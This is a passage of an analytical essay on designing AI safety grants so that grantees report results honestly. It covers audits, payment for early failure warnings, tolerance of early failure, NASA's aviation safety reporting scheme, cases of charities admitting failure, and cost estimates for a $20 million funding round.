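Delaying audits weakens deterrence. Suppose a group gains an extra $200,000 a year by overstating its results, and the audit takes place after three years. By then the group can have gained $600,000. If the further loss is still $1 million, the audit rate needed to deter this rises from 17% to 38%, even if audits catch every overstatement. Auditors could check facts within a few months of each annual report and estimate effects later.

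Auditors may still need to wait longer to see whether a law changed companies' behaviour. By then, the people who made the grant may have left, and the grantee may be doing something else. The funder should therefore arrange the audit when it makes the grant, by setting aside money for it, getting permission to contact the people the grantee works with and keeping a record of why it approved the grant. It should also protect those who admit failure, because staff who fear losing their jobs over an honest answer will tell an auditor little.

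## Rewarding candid reports of failure

A candid failure report is a grantee's own account of funded work that failed. A useful report covers what the grantee promised, what happened instead, when staff first noticed and how much money the project had spent by then. A grantee usually knows that a project is failing long before an auditor does. If the grantee reports the failure early, the funder can stop paying, help fix the problem or warn others against the same approach.

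### What counts as candour

When a funder rewards candour, grantees have a reason to fake it. A group can report a problem it has already solved, such as a website that launched late, and fill the rest of the page with lessons learned. This information would not change the funder's decision.

A grantee can also admit a small failure while leaving out a large one. A training programme might report that a workshop attracted 15 people instead of 30 without mentioning that only three of its last 40 trainees found work in the field. Such omissions are harder if the programme registered its targets in advance, because the funder can then see every target it missed.

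Publishing a negative research result may not be an admission of failure. A team that promised only to test a method has kept its promise even if the method doesn't work. It would have failed if it had never run the tests, or had run them too badly for anyone to interpret the results.

A funder can therefore ask two questions about an admission: whether it already knew, and whether the news should change what it does next.

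### Why grantees hide failures

Suppose a grantee's project has failed and the grantee hopes to renew a $500,000 grant. If it conceals the failure, it has a 70% chance of renewal, worth $350,000 on average. If it admits the failure, it has a 20% chance, worth $100,000 on average, so it can expect $250,000 more by concealing the failure.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that an auditor or someone else later discovers the failure, and that discovery costs the grantee $600,000 in lost grants. Concealing the failure is then worth $50,000 on average, while admitting it is still worth $100,000. With these figures, admitting the failure is worth more than concealing it once the chance of discovery exceeds about 42%.

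The funder could also reward honesty by renewing more of the grants whose holders admit failure. But if these grants are renewed as often as successful ones, grantees have no financial reason to work hard. Suppose successful projects have an 80% chance of renewal, and hard work raises a project's chance of success by 30 percentage points. The table shows the lowest renewal rate for admitted failures at which grantees earn as much, on average, by admitting failure as by hiding it, and how much hard work adds to their expected income at that rate.

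| Chance of discovery | Renewal rate needed for admitted failures | Value of hard work to the grantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | $15,000 |
| 25% | 40% | $60,000 |
| 50% | 10% | $105,000 |

A funder that is good at discovering failures can encourage honesty without being very generous to grantees that admit them, but one that never discovers failures has to be so generous that grantees gain little from working hard. However, a grantee that can safely hide a failure already has a 70% chance of renewal, so offering it the same chance for admitting the failure does not reduce its effort. The generous policy would weaken the incentive to work hard only for grantees that would have been honest anyway.

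### Paying for early warnings

*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models an employer who wants a worker to give early warning of failure. In a grant version of the model, the funder first announces what it will pay for each result. The grantee then decides how hard to work, which the funder cannot see. After that, the grantee privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it, and the funder decides whether to stop the project.

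The best contract pays the grantee most for success, least for a failure without warning, and an amount in between for a warning that leads the funder to stop the project. If success pays *S*, a warning pays *C* and a failure without warning pays nothing, the grantee will warn the funder whenever the chance of success is below *C*/*S*.

If a project stops after a warning, nobody will find out whether it would have succeeded, so the funder learns less about how hard the grantee worked. To keep the grantee working hard, the funder has to pay more for success.

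For example, suppose the funder gains $1 million if a project succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so it expects to lose money on any project with less than a 50% chance of success. If the grantee makes little effort, that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the grantee puts in an extra $20,000 worth of effort, the chance is the higher of two such random draws, which raises the average from 50% to 67%. The table compares three policies that each pay the grantee just enough to make the extra effort worthwhile.

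| Policy | Payment for success | Payment for a warning | Funder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask for warnings or stop projects | $120,000 | None | $253,000 |
| Stop every project below 50% | $240,000 | $120,000 | $247,000 |
| Stop only projects below 34% | $163,000 | $55,000 | $285,000 |

The best policy lets some projects continue even though the funder expects to lose money on them, and that promise is hard to keep. If a grantee admits that its project has a 40% chance of success, continuing will cost the funder $200,000 on average, before any payment to the grantee. But if grantees expect the funder to stop every project below 50%, the funder gets the result in the second row and would do better never to ask for warnings. Levitt and Snyder show that this can happen whenever a funder cannot commit to its policy.

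One solution is for the funder to let the grantee choose between a fixed payment for closing the project and the chance of a larger payment for success. Levitt and Snyder also suggest that it can help if the person in charge is too busy to intervene. The few dozen people who evaluate AI safety grants may already be that busy.

Warnings have no added downside if the funder uses them without interfering in the project. For example, the funder might respond to bad news by paying a second group to try another approach while the first group finishes its work. The funder can then still see how the first project turns out.

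In the model, everyone eventually learns whether a completed project succeeded. An AI safety funder could pay for an intermediate result, such as a law that passes, but grantees would then have a reason to inflate it.

### Tolerating early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) considers someone who can use a familiar method, try a new one or do very little. Suppose a grantee has a familiar method with a 70% chance of success each year. A new method has a 60% chance in its first year. If it works, it has a 90% chance in the second year, and if it fails, the grantee returns to the familiar method. Trying the new method produces an average of 1.42 successes over two years, compared with 1.40 for the familiar one. But a grantee that expects to lose its funding after one bad year will choose the familiar method.

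Manso finds that a funder who wants grantees to try new methods should reward success in the second year but not in the first, and should sometimes even pay for failure in the first year. In one example, a first-year failure is 1.33 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, while two successes in a row are only 1.10 times as likely. An early failure is therefore stronger evidence than two successes that the grantee tried something new.

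However, a grantee that did very little would fail even more often, so a funder that pays for early failure must also pay enough for later success to make work worthwhile. It must also commit to both years at the start, because a series of one-year contracts costs more and may not work at all.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for this effect among American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute typically funds scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. When it decides not to renew a scientist's funding, it keeps paying for two more years so that their laboratory doesn't have to close. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funds a specific project for three to five years and is less forgiving at renewal.

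The economists compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who relied mainly on ordinary grants such as those from the NIH. They excluded scientists who had no close match in the other group and adjusted for differences in earlier work. HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 97% more papers in the most-cited 1% of their field. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect this if they were taking more risks.

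Scientists were not randomly assigned to funders, and the Howard Hughes selectors may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do something new. The institute also gave its scientists more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than those with NIH funding. The gap in output took four to five years to appear, which is longer than many AI safety grants last. The economists studied tolerance of failure and did not measure whether scientists reported their failures honestly.

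In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) randomly assigned incentives to 379 people who ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district. The most profitable location was a school, but it needed a very different recipe, so people who experimented early were likely to earn less at first than if they had kept the old recipe.

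| Payment | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends early if profits are low in the first ten | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment of $2.50 if the game ends early | 65% |

The people on a fixed wage could also fail without penalty, but they did worse than those paid for their results in the last ten rounds. They seem to have been less careful, since only 55% kept proper notes, compared with 82% of the other group. Tolerating failure worked best when people were also paid for later success. A small payment on closure also reduced much of the harm from the threat of closure.

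Participants in the experiment earned about $24 each for an hour's work, so they had far less to lose than a grantee whose salary is at stake. They also couldn't misreport their results, because the computer recorded every profit and loss. A grantee that loses less by failing has less reason to hide a failure, but neither the experiment nor the field study shows how much more honest it would be.

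### Protecting pilots who report mistakes

Aviation provides better evidence on whether people will admit mistakes. From 1968 to 1971, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promised not to punish pilots who reported near collisions. It then ended the promise because it thought it had enough data, according to the official chronology in *FAA History Lesson* (Brown, 2007). The Cato Institute's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* gives an average of 1,620 reported near misses a year under the promise and 231 in 1972. Pilots had almost certainly stopped reporting most near misses, since flying cannot have become 86% safer in a year. Press attention and the number of agency staff available to handle reports also affect the count, but they are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

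In December 1974, an airline crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the same mountaintop. That airline had told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling anyone else.

The FAA set up a broader reporting scheme in 1975 and again promised immunity, but pilots' organisations would not support it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that they believed the agency had manipulated or left out data in its earlier study of near misses. The scheme succeeded only after NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, agreed to run it in 1976. This suggests that a promise of immunity may achieve little if people distrust whoever receives the reports.

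NASA's staff pass on reports of crimes and accidents, and remove names and other identifying details from the rest. At the industry's request, the original database also left out the airline and the model of aircraft. Dyer explains in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy* that pilots are protected from penalties only if they report within ten days and the violation was accidental and not a crime. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, and a pilot can use this protection only once every five years.

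NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has also issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, but NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. In 1979, the head of the FAA tried to narrow the immunity because it interfered with enforcement. The agency saw few safety benefits, although pilots' and airlines' organisations saw many.

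AI safety funders could pay an independent organisation to collect failure reports from grantees, remove the names and publish the lessons. The organisation would have to pass on evidence of fraud, as NASA does with reports of crimes. Anonymity would be harder to maintain, because only two or three groups may work on a given problem. This would help the field learn, but the funder couldn't use anonymous reports to decide whether to renew a particular grant.

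### What happened to charities that admitted failure

Engineers Without Borders Canada, a development charity, published its first annual failure report in 2008 and kept publishing them for most of the next decade. Staff and volunteers wrote short accounts of their mistakes. In 2011, the charity launched a website where other development organisations could publish their own accounts, but they contributed few compared with the number of projects that fail.

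That year, David Damberger, who had worked for the charity, gave a talk that showed why such reports might be useful. He described a new water system in Malawi in which 81 of 113 taps had stopped working within about 18 months. Another donor had built a similar system nearby a decade earlier, and it had failed in much the same way.

The charity kept raising money after admitting its failures, but nobody appears to have compared its income with that of similar charities that admitted none. Its staff also chose which failures to publish. A charity with a reputation for honesty has reason to choose failures that make good stories, and readers cannot tell what it left out.

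Evidence Action's decision to close No Lean Season involved much more money. The programme offered poor households in rural Bangladesh small travel loans to send someone to look for work in a city during the hungry months before the harvest. Early trials had been promising, and GiveWell named the programme a top charity in 2017. A larger trial that year found that the loans had neither increased migration nor raised incomes. Evidence Action stopped seeking money for the programme in 2018 and closed it in 2019, citing both the trial results and operational problems.

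Admitting one failure did not end Evidence Action's relationship with GiveWell, which publicly praised the decision and kept recommending the charity's deworming programme. In 2022, GiveWell supported the charity's water dispensers with the grant of about $65 million that later proved disappointing.

But Evidence Action could hardly have hidden the result, because outside researchers had run the trial and GiveWell was following it closely. The charity also had other large programmes to fall back on. The case shows that a funder can respond well to bad news, but it is little evidence of what a small group should expect if it admits something nobody else knows.

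### Admissions of failure in AI safety

A closer test came in December 2020, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The institute had kept most of this work secret, so outsiders would have had trouble discovering the failure. Five months later, it announced its largest donation to date, worth about $15.6 million, from an anonymous long-standing supporter, and another $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Both gifts were in cryptocurrency, which had risen sharply in value, and the donors might have given as much or more without the admission. Still, the admission did not stop the institute from raising money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another large grant for it in 2025.

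Recent examples are harder to interpret. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The team had hoped the tool would help detect harmful requests, but a much simpler method worked better, so the team gave the tool lower priority. By publishing these results, the team also admitted that it had invested heavily in something less useful than expected. But its members worked for a large company and did not need a funder to renew their grant.

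The advocacy group that ran out of money in 2025 did have a grant at stake, but its director mainly blamed funders. The Long-Term Future Fund closed mainly for reasons other than failed grants, so its 2026 closing announcement was not really an admission of failure either.

No public record from 2025 or 2026 appears to show an AI safety grantee admitting a failure that its funder did not know about and then winning or losing its next grant. Such cases may well exist, since grantees can tell funders bad news in private. No major AI safety funder appears to have published a policy on what happens to grantees who report bad news.

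The adviser behind the climate group's plan thinks donors should be willing to keep funding difficult work even if it misses every target. A grantee cannot rely on continued funding unless its own funder has promised it. A written policy could specify how soon a grantee must report a problem, who will see the report and what kinds of failure are protected. As in aviation, the protection should not cover fraud or deliberate breaches of the grant agreement.

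A funder could test such a policy by offering it to a random half of its grantees. Auditors who did not know which grantees had received the offer would later look for serious failures in both halves, and the funder would check what share of these the grantees had already reported. If the policy raised that share from 30% to 60%, the funder would need about 42 failures in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If a third of grants had a serious failure, the test would take about 250 grants, slightly more than Coefficient made in AI safety in 2025.

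### What candour costs

Publishing a failure helps a grantee's rivals as well as its colleagues. Competing applicants can cite it, and so can companies that oppose the grantee's policies. If an AI policy group admits that lawyers found its draft rules unworkable, lobbyists may quote the admission for years, even after the group has fixed the rules. A report may also embarrass an official who tried to help, or a former employee who has no chance to reply.

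Grantees can avoid much of this by reporting only to their funder, but then others may repeat the mistake, as the second airline did at Dulles. A compromise is to tell the funder immediately and publish a shorter account, without names, a year later. The funder also needs time to read the reports. If a fifth of Coefficient's 226 grants from 2025 each produced a report that took half a day to read and discuss, one person would need about four and a half weeks.

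Funders also have reasons to conceal failures, because they depend on donors who may judge them by their grantees. A funder that publishes 45 failures may look worse than one that publishes none, even if its grants were better. GiveWell's correction of its own published error is a useful example for grantees, but GiveWell is large and well known enough to survive some embarrassment.

Small groups risk the most by admitting failure. If an admission leads to the loss of one grant, an institute with ten equal grants loses a tenth of its income, but a group with a single grant loses all of it. Funders could reduce this risk by offering a closing payment. Suppose a three-person group spends $30,000 a month and has nine months of funding left when it realises its project is unlikely to work. If the funder lets it keep three months' money in return for closing the project, the staff have $90,000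 to live on while they look for other work, and the funder saves $180,000.

The payment should not be too large compared with the reward for success. If success earns this group a $300,000 renewal, the group gains by closing any project with less than a 30% chance of success. If the renewal is worth only $150,000, that threshold rises to 60%, so the group gains by closing some projects that would probably have succeeded.

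## Using the designs together: conflicts and total cost

Audits work much better when the funder and grantee have already agreed on written, dated targets. In the earlier example of a grantee with a further $1 million to lose, the funder had to audit 83% of grantees to deter exaggeration if audits detected a fifth of overstatements, but only 33% if they detected half. If agreeing on targets raises detection by that much, a funder with 100 grantees needs 50 fewer audits, which saves $750,000 at $15,000 each. Even if each grantee spends five days on its plan, the funder saves $1,500 for every day of grantees' time.

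Audits also give grantees a reason to admit failure, but a rate that deters exaggeration may be too low to make them do so. In the earlier example of a grantee with a failed project to hide, the grantee did better by admitting the failure only if the chance of discovery was above about 42%. If the funder audits one grant in six and nobody else is likely to notice, that chance is at most 17%. The funder could audit 42 of its 100 grantees instead of 17, which would cost another $375,000. Or it could keep the lower rate and renew at least half, instead of a fifth, of the grants whose holders admit failure.

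Neither approach works if the funder treats the failures it discovers as leniently as the ones grantees admit. If it renews a fifth of the grants in each group, a grantee loses nothing by hiding a failure and may get away with it. Grantees would also have little reason to report a failure if they could wait to see whether the funder had picked them for an audit. The funder should therefore set a deadline for failure reports and choose which grants to audit after it passes.

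### Keeping records while the criteria change

Rotating criteria makes it harder for a funder to learn from its audits. Suppose a funder audits 17 grants a year and wants to know whether its evaluators' scores predict the results. If it keeps the same criteria for three years, it can compare scores with results for 51 grants, and a correlation of about 0.28 would be statistically significant. If it changes the criteria every year, it has three separate groups of 17, and the correlation within a group would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the funder might never find out which criteria worked.

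The funder can avoid most of this problem by collecting the same indicators every year and changing only which ones affect funding. Auditors can also ask the same questions every year, such as whether the grantee did what it promised and whether anyone outside the organisation used the work. Grantees will learn these questions, so auditors should get the answers from people other than the grantees.

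Changing evaluators can also undermine a promise to be lenient about admitted failures. For example, the 2028 panel may prefer to fund new applicants rather than keep a promise the 2027 panel made. The funder should put the promise in the grant agreement and keep the money for it outside the panel's control.

### Public targets with random checks

Secret criteria don't fit well with written targets. If a funder agrees on six targets with a policy group and then judges the group on something else, the group has wasted its time planning for those targets and will take the next set less seriously. The group also can't report failing at something it doesn't know the funder wants.

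A funder can publish every target and still keep grantees somewhat uncertain by choosing at random, after the work is done, which targets to check. Suppose a full audit of six targets costs $15,000 and a partial audit of two costs $5,000. For $255,000, a funder with 100 grantees can do 17 full audits or 51 partial ones. The table shows the chance of catching a grantee who overstates results, assuming auditors detect any overstatement in the targets they check.

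| Targets overstated, out of six | 17 full audits | 51 partial audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 31% |
| 3 | 17% | 41% |
| 6 | 17% | 51% |

Partial audits are better at catching grantees that exaggerate often. But auditors need time to get to know a grantee, no matter how few targets they check. If a partial audit really costs $10,000, the funder can afford only 25. The funder would then have an 8% chance of catching a grantee that overstated one target and a 20% chance of catching one that overstated three, so partial audits would lose most of their advantage.

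### An illustrative $20 million round

Suppose a funder gives $20 million to 100 grantees, an average of $200,000 each. It pays its evaluators 2%, as Lightcone Commons does, and audits one grant in six at an assumed $15,000 per audit. Each grantee spends between half a day and five days on its plan and reports, the low and high estimates in the dispute over how long such plans take. The table assumes a grantee's time costs $500 a day.

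| Item | Cost | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | $400,000 | 2.0% |
| 17 audits | $255,000 | 1.3% |
| **Funder's total** | **$655,000** | **3.3%** |
| Grantees' time at half a day each (50 days) | $25,000 | 0.1% |
| Grantees' time at five days each (500 days) | $250,000 | 1.3% |

The funder would need evaluators anyway, so the audits are its main extra expense. The audits would pay for themselves if they stopped the funder from renewing two average-sized grants that had achieved nothing.

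The funder also reserves $1 million for grantees that report failure early. If ten do so and the funder renews five of their grants at $200,000 each, it will spend the whole reserve. This money goes to grantees, so it isn't overhead, but the funder could otherwise have made five more average-sized grants with it.

The fee may not cover all the evaluators' work. At $150 an hour, $400,000 pays for about 2,700 hours, or 27 hours per grant, but the evaluators also have to read the applications they reject. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says he has regularly spent more than the expected 30 hours on a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, sometimes several times more, and still not had enough time.

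### Changing one assumption at a time

**Smaller grants.** If the average grant is $30,000, the same $20 million supports about 667 grantees. Auditing one in six costs about $1.7 million, which raises the funder's total from 3.3% of the round to about 10%. Each audit costs half as much as the grant. If every grantee spends five days on plans and reports, that adds about 3,300 days of work, worth another 8% of the round. The evaluators earn only $600 per grant, instead of $4,000. It would make more sense to spend an hour on each grant checking whether the project produced anything, which would take about 83 days and cost roughly $42,000 at the same daily rate.

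**Several funders.** Suppose five funders share the original round equally, and each supports all 100 grantees but requests its own plans and does its own audits. Grantees spend 250 to 2,500 days on plans and reports. The funders pay about $1.3 million for 85 audits, but because they choose grantees independently, about 39 grantees are never audited while others are audited two or more times. If the funders coordinated, they could audit 61 grantees once each for $915,000, or audit only 17 and save about $1 million. They would also need to share their findings, because a grantee that one funder catches might otherwise lose only a fifth of its income.

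Lightcone Commons says that getting funded often means applying to dozens of funders and reframing the project for each. It tries to reduce this work by importing applications from other funders. Common applications save time even if funders judge them differently, so they seem easier to achieve than common targets.

**Weak audits.** Suppose 30 of the 100 grantees have overstated their results, but an audit detects only a tenth of overstatements. On average, the 17 audits will include about five of these grantees and detect 0.5 overstatements, so the funder spends about $500,000 for each one it detects. Donors also learn little when a grantee passes an audit, because the chance that it overstated its results falls only from 30% to 28%. A funder in this position should spend the $255,000 on something else, such as giving its evaluators more time to talk to people who have used the grantees'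 work.

### What reporting costs in practice

Surveys of charities suggest that reporting to a typical foundation takes closer to half a day a year than five days. The Packard Foundation (2026) surveyed its grantees and published the results alongside comparable figures for other funders. Grantees of the median funder spend about 15 hours on the application process and six hours a year on monitoring, reporting and evaluation. The most demanding funder's grantees typically spend 44 hours a year. But pre-registered plans might take longer than ordinary reports, since about a third of the median funder's grantees have never discussed with it how they will assess their results.

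These figures cover only successful applicants, so they leave out much of the total cost. *ACX Grants Results 2025*, from a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports 654 applications for 42 grants. At that rate, the $20 million round would attract about 1,560 applications. If each took 15 hours, applicants would spend about 2,900 days, worth nearly $1.5 million, more than twice the cost of the evaluators and audits combined. Larger and more specialised grants probably attract fewer applicants per grant. But even with three per grant, applicants would spend a total of about 560 days applying, more than the highest estimate for plans and reports.

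Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, gives an extreme example. If 300 people each spend a day applying for a fellowship that pays one researcher for a year, they use more research time than the fellowship provides.

Shortening the first application could therefore save more time than cutting reports. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals offering about $10 million, says the initial application should take under an hour for anyone who already has a project in mind. If all 1,560 applicants in the example spent an hour each, they would need about 195 days. The funder could then ask only the promising applicants for more information. Short applications are also quick to polish, especially with AI. In the Packard survey, 21% of grantees said they used generative AI for fundraising work such as writing grant applications, and 19% for work such as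 reporting and evaluation.

Foundations seem less sure of their own costs. In an older survey by CEP, which studies foundations, the median foundation spent $200,000 a year on evaluation, but only 35% of respondents were quite or extremely confident in their estimates. Evaluation has since become more common. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Learning and Evaluation* (2025) found that 96% of American grantmakers had evaluated their work at least occasionally between 2022 and 2024, compared with 77% in its 2017 study.

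Funders that do more evaluations may not use them. The Center for Evaluation Innovation's *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices 2020* (2020) reports that getting foundations to use their evaluations remains a major challenge. In 2019, the median foundation had one evaluator for almost 16 programme staff, compared with one for every ten in 2015.

### The case for asking less

Supporters of trust-based philanthropy want funders to give unrestricted multi-year grants and ask for little paperwork. They argue that grantees usually know best how to spend the money, and that much reporting takes time from useful work without affecting anyone's decisions. A grantee whose income doesn't depend on its next report also has less reason to exaggerate.

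Many American foundations have moved in this direction. Exponent Philanthropy's *Key Insights from the 2025 Foundation Operations & Management Report* says 62% of funders had streamlined their applications and 58% had simplified their reporting. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025) reports that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health funder, raised unrestricted support from 0.3% of its grantmaking in 2016 to 21% in 2025. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 American charities, though these were to explore uses of AI in local services, arts and journalism rather than for AI safety.

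The Packard Foundation's experience offers weak evidence about gaming. The foundation cut unnecessary reporting and other requirements in 2020, according to its *2025 grantee perception report*. The median time grantees spent on its requirements over the life of a grant fell from 40 hours in the 2020 survey to 25 in 2025. On a scale from 1 to 7, grantees' rating of the pressure they felt to change their priorities to win funding fell from 2.08 to 1.86. This rating is close to a measure of gaming at the application stage. But it had been 1.96 in 2018, before the cuts, so the later drop may have little to do with them. Rejected applicants, who might have felt more pressure, did not take part.

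The evidence that lower stakes reduce gaming is better in other fields. The Kentucky pupils, for example, made much smaller gains on the test that carried no rewards for schools. No study described here randomly assigned grantees to restricted or unrestricted funding and then checked their claims.

*ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* shows what a funder can learn from simply asking grantees how things went. The programme had spent about $3 million over two rounds. Some grantees reported bad news without much prompting. One had hoped to influence how the World Health Organization chooses flu strains for vaccines, but concluded that this was not feasible. Another said its original plan to teach forecasting to European policymakers had not worked out, though it had since found another way to run workshops.

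The lobbying groups' reports were the most impressive, but Alexander wondered whether lobbyists were just better at sounding successful. Two of the groups singled out for praise, one working on AI policy in Australia and the other on kidney donation in the United States, won further grants of $65,000 and $94,000. Their work may well have deserved the money, but a funder that asks for informal updates and then considers renewals still gives grantees a reason to make those updates sound good.

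Multi-year grants also raise the stakes of the original application. Suppose the stakes of a one-year grant are 1 in the score model, which gives a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality. If the funder awards three years' money in a single decision, the stakes rise to 3 and the correlation falls to 0.32. For those three years the grantee has less reason to game its reports, but the funder is more likely to have chosen the wrong grantee.

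Starting with a small grant may not solve this. The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which Bak-Coleman criticises for resembling a startup accelerator, gives eight teams $250,000 each for six months, then has them compete for $10 million in longer-term funding. The small grants let the funder see some work before committing more money, but the teams have a strong incentive to spend those six months on whatever will impress the judges.

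A rolling grant would keep the stakes lower. The funder starts with one year's money and adds another year's money every six months unless it finds a serious problem. After two years, the grantee has three years of funding ahead of it, and from then on the funder adds a year's money annually. No single decision is worth more than about a year's income, and a grantee that reports bad news still has time to recover or find other work. But the funder may keep supporting mediocre groups whose problems are never serious enough to stop an extension.

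### When to use none of these designs

A funder should not ask for evaluation results it won't act on. If it has decided to support an institute for ten years whatever happens, annual targets and audits only take up the institute's time. Before requesting an evaluation, a funder should decide what result would change its mind, and skip the evaluation if none would.

These designs are rarely worth using for small, one-off grants. ACX Grants gave some projects $5,000 in 2025, a third of the assumed cost of one audit. Recipients who don't expect another grant have little to gain from exaggerating their results afterwards, though they may have exaggerated in their applications.

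Evaluators who can see the work for themselves may not need a formal system. A researcher who uses a grantee's software every week will notice if it stops working, and will probably learn more from using it than from a report. But the evaluator has to know the work, not just like the people who do it.

Urgent grants may also have to go ahead without these defences. If legislators will vote on an AI safety bill in three weeks, a group that needs $40,000 to brief them cannot spend two of those weeks negotiating targets. The funder can decide quickly based on what it knows about the group, and introduce a plan when the group asks for more money.
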